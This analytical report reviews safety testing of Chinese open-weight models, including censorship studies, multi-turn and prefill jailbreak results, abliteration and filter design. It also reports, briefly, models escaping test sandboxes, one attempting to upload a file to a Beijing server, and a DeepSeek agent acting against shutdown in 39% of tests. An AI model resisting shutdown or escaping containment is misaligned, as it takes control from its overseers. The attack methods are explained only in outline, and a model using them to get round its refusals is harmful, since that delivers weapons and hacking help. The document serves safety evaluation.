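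Chinese models keep to official positions, as Chinese rules require. But the rules may not explain all of the test results, because other causes, including the tests themselves, could produce some of them.

CAISI chooses which statements count as Party talking points, and it belongs to a government with its own views on Taiwan and Xinjiang. In July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were already scoring Chinese models against Beijing's positions. A State Department official spoke of publishing the results to raise awareness of the risks. The alignment score measures agreement only with Beijing's positions, so an American model could repeat Washington's positions without penalty, and the score can't show which country's models are more slanted overall.

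A slanted list might inflate the gap between DeepSeek and the American models, but it does not affect whether R1 answers a question at all. Other testers also use claims that are easier to check than a political narrative. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, tested five Chinese models on ten claims from pro-China sources, including one that Taiwan's president holds a mainland Chinese identity card. The models behaved nearly the same in English and Mandarin.

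Training data is a more serious alternative explanation. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese web, and state media fill part of the gap. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and notes that the effects may reach models built in America. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier to look for sanitised content and found signs of censorship bias in every model it examined. Training data could also explain the language gap CAISI found, since a model asked in Chinese draws more on Chinese text. The filing could explain it equally well, because a developer that needs to pass a Chinese assessment has most reason to train on questions in Chinese.

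Refusals are harder to explain by training data. A model that had never read about an event would give a poor answer or make one up rather than refuse. R1 gave full answers once a prefill attack had started its reasoning, and it planned the code for Falun Gong before declining to write it, so it was capable of both tasks it refused. Pan and Xu also found evidence that data isn't the whole explanation. Each model refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness or a cautious style can't explain it either.

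That points to deliberate training, though perhaps not much of it. When Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a training set of 1,000 examples, a small Qwen model trained on the set censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions on the subject. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to other political subjects not included in the training set. A developer could therefore produce strong political refusals with few examples, or introduce some by accident when training on another model's answers.

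It remains unclear whether the government's rules are the reason for the training. Pan and Xu note that the version of ChatGLM they studied, released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused far less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM is a single model, its academic origins may also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have established a cause. Liu and colleagues are equally careful. In their comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. When they reassigned the country labels in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

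Official accounts of enforcement are more direct evidence. Pan and Xu cite a campaign that the cyberspace regulator ran between April and July 2025. Partway through, the regulator reported that companies including 360 had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu also quote a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's teams focused strongly on politically sensitive questions when they audited models. This pressure exists alongside the filing and would continue without it. Chinese internet companies were already removing political content on the government's behalf long before the Measures.

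Developers probably block more than the rules require. A company risks more by letting a forbidden answer through than by blocking a harmless one, so it has reason to be overcautious. No rule required Moonshot to block questions about Nintendo's accounts, or DeepSeek to refuse a request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, a refusal Pan and Xu also recorded. The filing even limits how many harmless questions a model may refuse.

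DeepSeek's own models show that the level of censorship is left largely to the developer. V3 and R1 came out within weeks of each other under the same standard, yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the questions that R1 always censored. Some of that gap comes from the test's design, because the team chose questions that R1 had failed and ran V3 through Microsoft's cloud. But if a filing dictated the level of censorship, the two models should have been more alike.

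## Qwen in two comparative studies of open-weight models

Qwen models differ in how well they resist attacks, much as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differed on politics. Testers usually compare one or more of them with other developers' models, using the same requests and the same grader for every model. Two of these comparisons used attacks that the filing doesn't cover. Cisco tried multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, and FAR.AI tried prefill attacks on 50, including several versions of Qwen3.

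### Why a refusal can fail over several messages

Each time a user sends a message, a chatbot's model processes the whole conversation again and writes a continuation. Harmful requests are easiest to recognise when they are stated plainly in a single message. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful purpose may not be visible in any one message, because the user starts with requests that many honest people make and goes only slightly further with each message. The model's own answers are also part of the conversation, so after several helpful replies, another helpful reply is the most likely continuation.

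*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared attacks sent in one message with the same attacks split across several, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each piece of an attack looked harmless by itself. For some models, the success rates of the two formats differed by as much as 50%.

*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, found that safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. It attributes the drop to a gradual shift in context, with each harmless turn moving the model a little closer to unsafe subjects. That is plausible, but attackers tend to leave the harmful part until late in the conversation, which could produce the same pattern. Either way, a filter that reads each message separately can miss the attack for the same reason the model does.

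### Cisco's eight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests run for Cisco. In the single-turn test, the researchers sent each model 1,024 prompts from a private collection, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, they wrote 96 malicious aims and paired each with five strategies, such as role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a task into parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacking messages, adapted them to the replies and judged whether the attack had achieved its aim. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

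The last column of the table is a calculation, explained below.

| Model | Developer's country | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 21.97% | 92.78% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | United States | 16.70% | 87.02% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.70% | 86.18% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.07% | 79.65% | 86% |
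| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | United States | 6.35% | 54.20% | 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | China | 7.42% | 48.36% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | United States | 6.35% | 39.66% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | United States | 15.33% | 25.86% | 81% |

Qwen3-32B had the fourth-lowest attack success rate for single prompts but the third-highest for conversations, and the widest gap between the two of any model tested. All five conversational strategies worked about equally well on it, with success rates from 81.75% for recasting a refused request to 89.33% for gradual escalation, so training it against only one of them would probably not have helped much.

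The developer's country does not predict these results well. Llama did about as badly as Qwen, and Mistral's model did worse. Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air resisted attacks in conversation better than Microsoft's Phi-4, and the attack success rate against it was 38 percentage points lower than against Qwen3-32B, which is also Chinese.

Chang and colleagues report that multi-turn success rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates (1.7 to 8.5 times in the table). Part of this rise may come from giving the attacker more chances. If each single-turn rate were the chance of success on one try, ten independent tries would produce the rates in the last column. For six of the eight models, the calculated rate is within nine points of the measured multi-turn rate. Qwen3-32B is one of the two exceptions, with a measured rate 12 points above the calculated one. This check is rough because the two tests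 used different requests, turns in a conversation aren't independent, and ten is the top of Cisco's range for average conversation length. Still, it makes the rise weaker evidence that the models are especially vulnerable in long conversations.

Gemma is the other exception, at 55 points below. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety, but the only Gemma model they tested has one billion parameters. Such a small model may fail to follow a long conversation or be unable to do what the attacker wants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is closer in size to Qwen3-32B, and attacks on it succeeded less than half as often, so an open-weight model of this size can resist attacks much better than Qwen's did.

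Cisco attributes Qwen's result to Alibaba training for helpfulness and breadth and leaving safety to the companies that deploy the model. The evidence is mostly that Alibaba's technical report, like DeepSeek's and Mistral's, doesn't discuss safety, according to Chang and colleagues. The explanation is consistent with the table, but leaving safety out of a report is weak evidence of how a model was trained.

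The precision of the multi-turn rates is hard to judge. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model. But Qwen's rate for one of the five strategies is 89.23%, which requires at least 65 conversations. Llama's 87.02% cannot be a share of 499 conversations either. The percentages may be based on something other than whole conversations. Chang and colleagues warn that the automated judge may have made errors in both directions. They ran the tests with a product that Cisco sells.

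Their single-turn rate for gpt-oss-20b, at least, roughly agrees with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98.2% of the time.

Cisco's follow-up covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The most vulnerable of these American models did about as badly as Qwen3-32B, so Qwen's multi-turn result was not limited to open-weight models. The least vulnerable did far better than any of the eight open-weight models.

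### How prefill attacks work

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates the probability of the next token *y*ₜ from the request *x* and everything in the answer so far:

*P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Refusal training makes a model very likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. In a prefill attack, the user sets the first *k* tokens of the answer to an opening that agrees to help, and the model continues from token *k* + 1. A refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. If training has mainly affected the first few words of an answer, little else prevents the model from complying.

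A hosted service normally accepts the user's message and writes the whole reply, although several providers let users write the start of the reply, which is called prefilling. On a private copy, the user controls all the text that the model continues, and a prefilling attack takes very little code. Naseh and colleagues used prefilling to get past R1's political censorship.

### FAR.AI's test of 50 models

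*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports tests that Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran for FAR.AI on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers used 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about CBRN weapons, and 23 kinds of prefilled opening. Each kind had five versions, so they tried each request 115 times. For their main measure, they counted a request as answered if any of the 115 tries succeeded.

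With so many attempts, some models would give at least one harmful answer to many of the requests even without prefilling. Struppek and colleagues therefore also put each request to the models 115 times with no prefill. In this control test, R1-0528 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could add little to its rate. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next, a newer Qwen model than the one Cisco tested, refused most consistently.

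With prefilling, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. In a comparison of large recent models, a single kind of prefilled opening reached a success rate of 74% on Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and more than 90% on R1-0528, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. The reasoning version, Qwen3-Next Thinking, was the most resistant; the most effective standard opening worked on about 32% of the requests, and all 23 kinds together worked on 75%.

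An opening tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the rate from 32% to 54.8%, and a refinement that also cut the model's reasoning short raised it to 83.8%. Struppek and colleagues put little work into these tailored versions, so even the study's strongest result gives no reason to rely on the model's refusals.

Two automated graders scored the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both judged the answer harmful and one of them also rated it as strong practical help. This standard is stricter than the "affirmative answer" Cisco used in its R1 test. The study didn't check whether the answers were correct, although correctness matters for weapons. Most requests were general questions rather than the technical problems that someone building a weapon would face.

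### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models were not more resistant to attack. Within the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families, models of different sizes were about equally vulnerable. The same was true of most Qwen3 models, though Qwen3-30B was slightly more resistant than Qwen3-32B, the model in Cisco's study. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, the larger models were easier to attack.

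Reasoning helped some models resist the attacks. A model that works through a request before answering has a second chance to recognise the harm, but an attacker can also write the beginning of the reasoning. When attacks succeeded on R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen models, the models usually gave the harmful details in their reasoning and often refused in their final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful passages they read were typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

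OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was harder to attack in this way. Openings placed in its reasoning worked on 25% of the requests. When the team made the model skip its reasoning, the rate rose to at least 99%, but its score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points, depending on the opening. An opening tailored to the model avoided most of this loss and still worked on 92.2% of the requests.

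Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of three models altered by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals. With no prefill and five tries per request, the altered Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of the requests and the altered Instruct version to 91.6%. A grading model chose the altered Qwen models' answers over those from prefill attacks in more than 85% of comparisons, while for gpt-oss it mostly chose the prefilled answers. Making Qwen3-Next more resistant to prefilling would therefore not stop an attacker with a copy of the model from using abliteration instead.

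### Qwen3Guard

One of FAR.AI's two graders was Qwen3Guard, a filter that Alibaba publishes separately from its chat models. It reads a user's message or a model's answer and labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harm:

- violence, including making or obtaining weapons;
- non-violent crime, including hacking;
- sexual content;
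- personal information;
- suicide and self-harm;
- unethical acts, such as discrimination and hate speech;
- politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures;
- copyright violations;
- jailbreaks, which the filter looks for only in users' messages.

CBRN weapons have no category of their own, just as they have none in the filing's list of 31 risks.

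The "controversial" label is for content that some hosts would allow and others would block. The filter treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. One version of Qwen3Guard reads a complete text, while another checks an answer token by token, so a host can stop the answer partway through. Both versions come in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and cover 119 languages and dialects.

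The Qwen team reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The largest version of Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on seven English tests of users' messages, ahead of the best rival's 87.0. But for each test, the Qwen team counted whichever mode scored higher, while a host has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit its users. Using either mode for all seven tests gives an average of about 86, slightly below the rival's. On models' answers, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes, scoring about 84 in strict mode and 82 in loose mode against 79.9 for the best rival.

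The Qwen team's filter has its largest lead on politically sensitive answers. On the team's own Chinese test of these, its largest version scores 90.4 in strict mode, compared with 46.5 for the best rival. Foreign filters follow different rules on political content, so the test partly measures agreement with Alibaba's policy, but the result does show that the filter suits a company that has to meet Chinese content rules.

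In the report, the Qwen team also tested the safety of a chat model, Qwen3-4B, by giving it 2,000 harmful prompts and having two other models grade the answers. When the model's reasoning was switched off, one grader rated 64.7% of its answers safe and the other rated 47.5% safe. The team then trained the model further, with rewards based on Qwen3Guard's labels and on helpfulness. The two figures rose to 98.1% and 86.5%, and the model refused less often. When the team rewarded safety alone, the model scored almost perfectly on safety by refusing nearly everything.

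This extra training is a model-level safeguard, but Qwen3Guard is a system-level one. Downloading a Qwen chat model doesn't install it. Qwen's model card shows that the user has to load the filter as a second model and pass each text to it.

A company that runs a customer service bot on Qwen has good reason to filter the bot's answers with Qwen3Guard, since it has to deal with any misuse by its customers. FAR.AI's main results counted an attack as a success only if Qwen3Guard judged the answer harmful, so a host running the same filter on its model's answers could have caught all of those successes. The results can't show how many harmful answers the filter missed. Publishing Qwen3Guard helps honest users protect their services, but does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse of a downloaded model, because the attacker decides whether to run the filter.

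### A flagship without weights

Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed. The model is available only through Alibaba's apps and API. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* reports that smaller Qwen4 models will have open weights.

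Ding and Anderson link the decision to the October export draft but don't quote Alibaba giving a reason. The draft would cover models of this size, but it would also grant automatic licences to open-source releases, so it would not have forced Alibaba to keep the weights closed.

Alibaba's top Qwen models had also been closed since late 2025, well before the draft, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same publisher, calls it the first Max model with downloadable weights. The downloadable version handled only text. Qwen4-Max therefore returns to Alibaba's earlier practice of keeping its top models closed.

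Money is a likely motive. When Alibaba launched the closed Qwen3.6-Plus earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that the company wanted more revenue from business customers because its cloud division faced strong competition from ByteDance. Customers can run an open-weight model without paying Alibaba, but only Alibaba or a company it has licensed can provide a closed one.

Safety may have played a part too. Alibaba removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills, kept data useful for defence, and added training against CBRN risks. Its own experts concluded that the model was significantly safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026). Removing data limits what a model can do, not just what it agrees to do, so this safeguard should withstand prefilling and abliteration better than trained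 refusals. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach balances cost and effectiveness well but can't remove all the risk.

These measures came three weeks after an unfavourable report on another current Qwen model. Stan reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere claimed the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing models, and one incident doesn't show how often the model would behave this way. The incident also differs in kind from the failures Cisco and FAR.AI measured, because it concerns what an agent does with a user's files.

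Because Qwen4-Max is closed, outsiders can test it only through Alibaba's service, together with any filters the service applies. They can still try multi-turn attacks, but they can't edit the weights, and they can use prefill attacks only if the API allows them. They will be able to use all three methods on the smaller Qwen4 models.

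## Kimi from K2.5 to K3.1 Pro

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Moonshot went on publishing the weights of its largest models. It followed K2.5 with K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the K3.1 Pro weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November 2026. Outsiders bypassed the refusals of several of these models. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also tried a different kind of protection by leaving material about hacking out of part of the training.

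### Mindgard's jailbreak of K2.6 and K3 Swarm

In July 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and both models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's later report, Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan said that a jailbroken model would discuss any subject and freely make suggestions about other dangerous subjects.

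A jailbreak that works on every subject is often called universal. It is more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request, because it can be reused. If someone takes 40 hours to develop a universal jailbreak and uses it for 200 requests, that averages 12 minutes of work per answer. Anyone who copies the finished text has almost no work to do.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot about the problem on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only recently, after the BBC had asked the company for comment. Garraghan defended the publication, saying that Mindgard had warned the developer first and left out essential details of the method. The omission makes the attack harder to copy and the claim harder to check. The press accounts don't give a success rate or the number of requests or attempts, so the finding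 is evidence that a jailbreak exists, but not that one is easy to find or works reliably.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing and was discussing the results with Mindgard. It was also conducting an internal review, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. In an email to Mindgard, partly shared with the BBC, Moonshot asked for more information and said its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations.

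Moonshot's reply doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding, since a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when jailbroken. The reply would count against the finding only if Moonshot's internal evaluations had included jailbreaks of similar strength, and the reported excerpt doesn't mention any.

Mindgard did not establish whether the answers about weapons and assassinations would work in practice. It argues that the safeguards should have prevented such conversations whether or not the answers were useful, as GeekWeek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania* also reports. That is a reasonable standard for refusal training, but failing it is weak evidence of how much the models would help someone build a weapon, because a confident answer with a wrong step might only waste an attacker's time.

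Mindgard also claimed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the model's computing resources and connect to the internet, making it a possible base for cyberattacks. This matters mainly for hosted services, because people who run their own copy supply the computers and internet connection themselves and could attack from those machines without the model.

The effect of a host's filters is hard to separate from the behaviour of the weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights on another company's servers. The first set-up had a filter and used reasoning, while the second had neither, so a difference between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. To isolate the filter's effect, a tester would have to switch it on and off and change nothing else, as DeepSeek did in its own test of R1.

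### K3 and the sandbox

K3 drew a second complaint in August, this time about hacking. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, reported that the model had escaped a UK AISI sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacked guardrails and was "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

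An escape from a sandbox is weak evidence about a model's guardrails against misuse. It shows that the model was able and inclined to leave its test environment and that the environment had a security flaw, but not whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks and, unlike K3, had gone on to hack outside organisations.

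The joint test by CAISI and UK AISI is better evidence for Singer's view of the safeguards. NIST reports that in that test, K3's safeguards let the model help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

### Leaving hacking out of the training

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and described how it had limited the model's hacking ability. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found cyber-related content and vulnerability research tasks in two stages of training, mid-training and reinforcement learning. In mid-training, a model that has already learned from a very large body of text is trained on a further, more selective collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both stages and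 kept the general programming work.

Like Alibaba's similar measure for Qwen4-Max, this one is meant to limit what the model can do. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights, where anyone who bypasses or removes the refusals can use it. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails in the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark.

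Getting past a refusal achieves much less if the model never learned the hacking technique, because it may respond with a program that fails. The attacker would have to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing power than removing a refusal.

The protection still has gaps, because an agent with web access can read about a technique it never saw in training, and a model that understands programs well can work out some attacks for itself. Removing hacking knowledge also hinders defenders, who need to find the same flaws to repair them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, but the more hacking knowledge it removes, the less the model can help with that.

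Moonshot's evidence for the measure comes from xdev-bench-hard, an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without the measure scored 90.5%. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives scores for K3.1 Pro and its rivals on this test and two other hacking benchmarks.

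| Model | xdev-bench-hard (internal) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | not given | not given |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 100 | 42.4 |

The internal test is probably very small. All four of its known scores, including the 90.5% for the unreleased version, match whole numbers out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 12). If the test has 21 tasks, the fall from 90.5% to 81.0% with the measure in place is a difference of two tasks. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about half the time if their results on the tasks were independent. The fall may be real, but on this evidence it could easily be chance.

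Two days after the announcement, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights came out. Now that the weights are out, anyone with enough hardware can measure K3.1 Pro on public benchmarks. But Moonshot has not released the 90.5% version, so nobody else can repeat the comparison to measure how much difference the missing data made.

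Even if the fall is real, K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than the model it replaced. The Indian Express reports that it outperformed its predecessor on the internal test. Its reported score on the public benchmark, ExploitBench, is also higher. K3 scored 32.2% in the government test, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, close to that American average. The testers and probably the set-ups differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

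The way Moonshot built K3.1 Pro may explain why the measure had only a limited effect. IT之家 and Maier both describe the model as K3 with further training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text. Moonshot seems to have withheld extra hacking practice without removing that knowledge, and better general programming skills would have helped the model with exploits anyway.

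This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, which was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company concedes the model can still identify security flaws, but claims it does so less well than other advanced models. The table supports this claim, although the figures come from Moonshot. On the internal test, the version without the measure would have beaten DeepSeek's model by one task, while the released version trails it by one.

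The press accounts describe no similar removal for chemistry or biology. Moonshot reports a score of 80.6 for K3.1 Pro on BioMysteryBench, and between 78.9 and 81.9 for the three American models. The benchmark tests biology but not weapons knowledge. If Moonshot left its biology training unchanged, a downloaded copy depends on trained refusals to prevent misuse of that ability.

### FAR.AI's test of K3.1 Pro

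FAR.AI published a test of those refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), on 9 November, within a week of the weights' release. The researchers asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with a prefill attack it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

The 0.3% is a strong result for Moonshot's refusal training. A nonzero rate that low requires at least 286 graded answers, so it doesn't rest on a few lucky refusals. The result also makes Moonshot's reply to Mindgard more believable, although the reply concerned earlier models. A tester who used only direct requests would have rated K3.1 Pro among the safest models available. If the filing's bank of questions to refuse contained only direct requests like these, the model would easily pass the 95% mark.

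The 99.4% comes from a simpler attack than the headline figures in FAR.AI's earlier study of 50 models, which counted an attack as successful if one of 115 tries worked. For K3.1 Pro, the researchers used the same short text every time, so an attacker who has it needs no skill in writing jailbreaks and doesn't have to adapt it to the subject. A single kind of opening had already worked on more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's model of November 2025, so a year of development seems to have done little to fix this weakness.

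FAR.AI's "up to 99.4%" is the highest compliance rate it measured, not an average. A compliance rate also doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The model could agree to nearly every hacking request and still fail at some of the tasks because of the missing training data. FAR.AI's figure measures willingness to help after an attack, while Moonshot's 81.0% measures ability, so the two don't conflict.

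Some, but not all, closed models have done much better against FAR.AI's attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would need to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. All four are hosted services, so filters may account for part of the difference from K3.1 Pro.

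The main obstacle to misusing a private copy of K3.1 Pro may be its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Storing even the compressed weights in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would require more. Few individuals own this much hardware, though they can rent it.

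## DeepSeek V4 tested by American and Chinese groups

FAR.AI found a similar weakness in DeepSeek V4 Pro six months before it tested K3.1 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly but complied with nearly all of them after a jailbreak.

Two other groups published tests of the V4 line in 2026. CAISI (2026) measured V4 Pro's capabilities and running cost. Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, tested whether an agent running on the newer V4.1 Flash-1017 keeps to its instructions and lets people stop it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

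| Tester | Model | How it ran the model | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | On its own cloud servers | Capability and cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
| FAR.AI | V4 Pro | Through DeepSeek's API | Refusals, with and without attacks | No direct request answered; attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Through DeepSeek's API | Behaviour of an agent at work | Acted against shutdown in 39% of tests after a bare warning, 2% when told to allow it |

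### CAISI's missing safeguard results

CAISI's page of 1 May 2026 gives no safeguard results for V4 Pro. In September 2025, CAISI reported on jailbreaks and agent hijacking for DeepSeek's models. It doesn't explain why the new page covers neither, so it's unclear whether it ran such tests on V4 Pro. V4 Pro was later a comparison model in the government tests of summer 2026.

Only one of CAISI's results, a hacking score, bears directly on misuse. CAISI estimated from a subset of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that V4 Pro could solve 32% of the full set. In these exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, also scored 32%, while Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The score gives some idea of how useful V4 Pro would be to an attacker if it complied with their requests. FAR.AI's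 test, published ten days later, measured how easily it complies.

### Three attacks through DeepSeek's API

FAR.AI's requests were about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other activities related to terrorism. Each of its three attacks worked on nearly all of the requests, and the success rate was at least 98% for every subject.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
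|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, first written for DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Jailbreak based on a false claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the standing instructions |
| Prefill attack | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the opening of the answer |

Someone using a chat app controls only the user's message, so they could use only the public jailbreak. FAR.AI didn't test DeepSeek's app, which may have stronger filters than the API. In DeepSeek's own test of R1, its filter stopped most ready-made jailbreaks. On V4 Pro's API, either no comparable filter was running or all three attacks got past it. DeepSeek could stop the prefill attack on its own service by no longer letting customers write the opening of an answer.

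FAR.AI describes these as attacks that people with little skill could carry out. That is fair for the public jailbreak, which anyone could copy from social media. The times for the other two attacks presumably come from people who break safeguards professionally, and a beginner might need much longer.

Struppek and colleagues give neither the number of requests nor their grading rules. If 99.6% is a simple share of answers, there were at least 223 answers, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of a comparison model is a bigger problem. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard offers a rough substitute, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on it. Like those two models, V4 Pro was a hosted service in this test, and DeepSeek was free to add equally strong filters.

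V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Its answers to the harmful requests were detailed, though FAR.AI doesn't report checking whether they were correct.

### An old jailbreak on a new version

FAR.AI used the public jailbreak unchanged on V4 Pro. Someone had shared it on social media when V3.2 was DeepSeek's current model.

A jailbreak that works on a new model reveals more about the developer's testing if it is an old one, because DeepSeek can't foresee every attack but can easily check known ones. A tester adds the published text to a list of harmful requests, runs them on the new version and counts the answers, much as programmers use regression testing to check for old bugs before each release. This jailbreak had a success rate of 100%, so the first dozen requests would have exposed the problem. DeepSeek therefore either didn't try it on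 V4 Pro or tried it and released the model anyway, but FAR.AI's result isn't enough to determine which happened.

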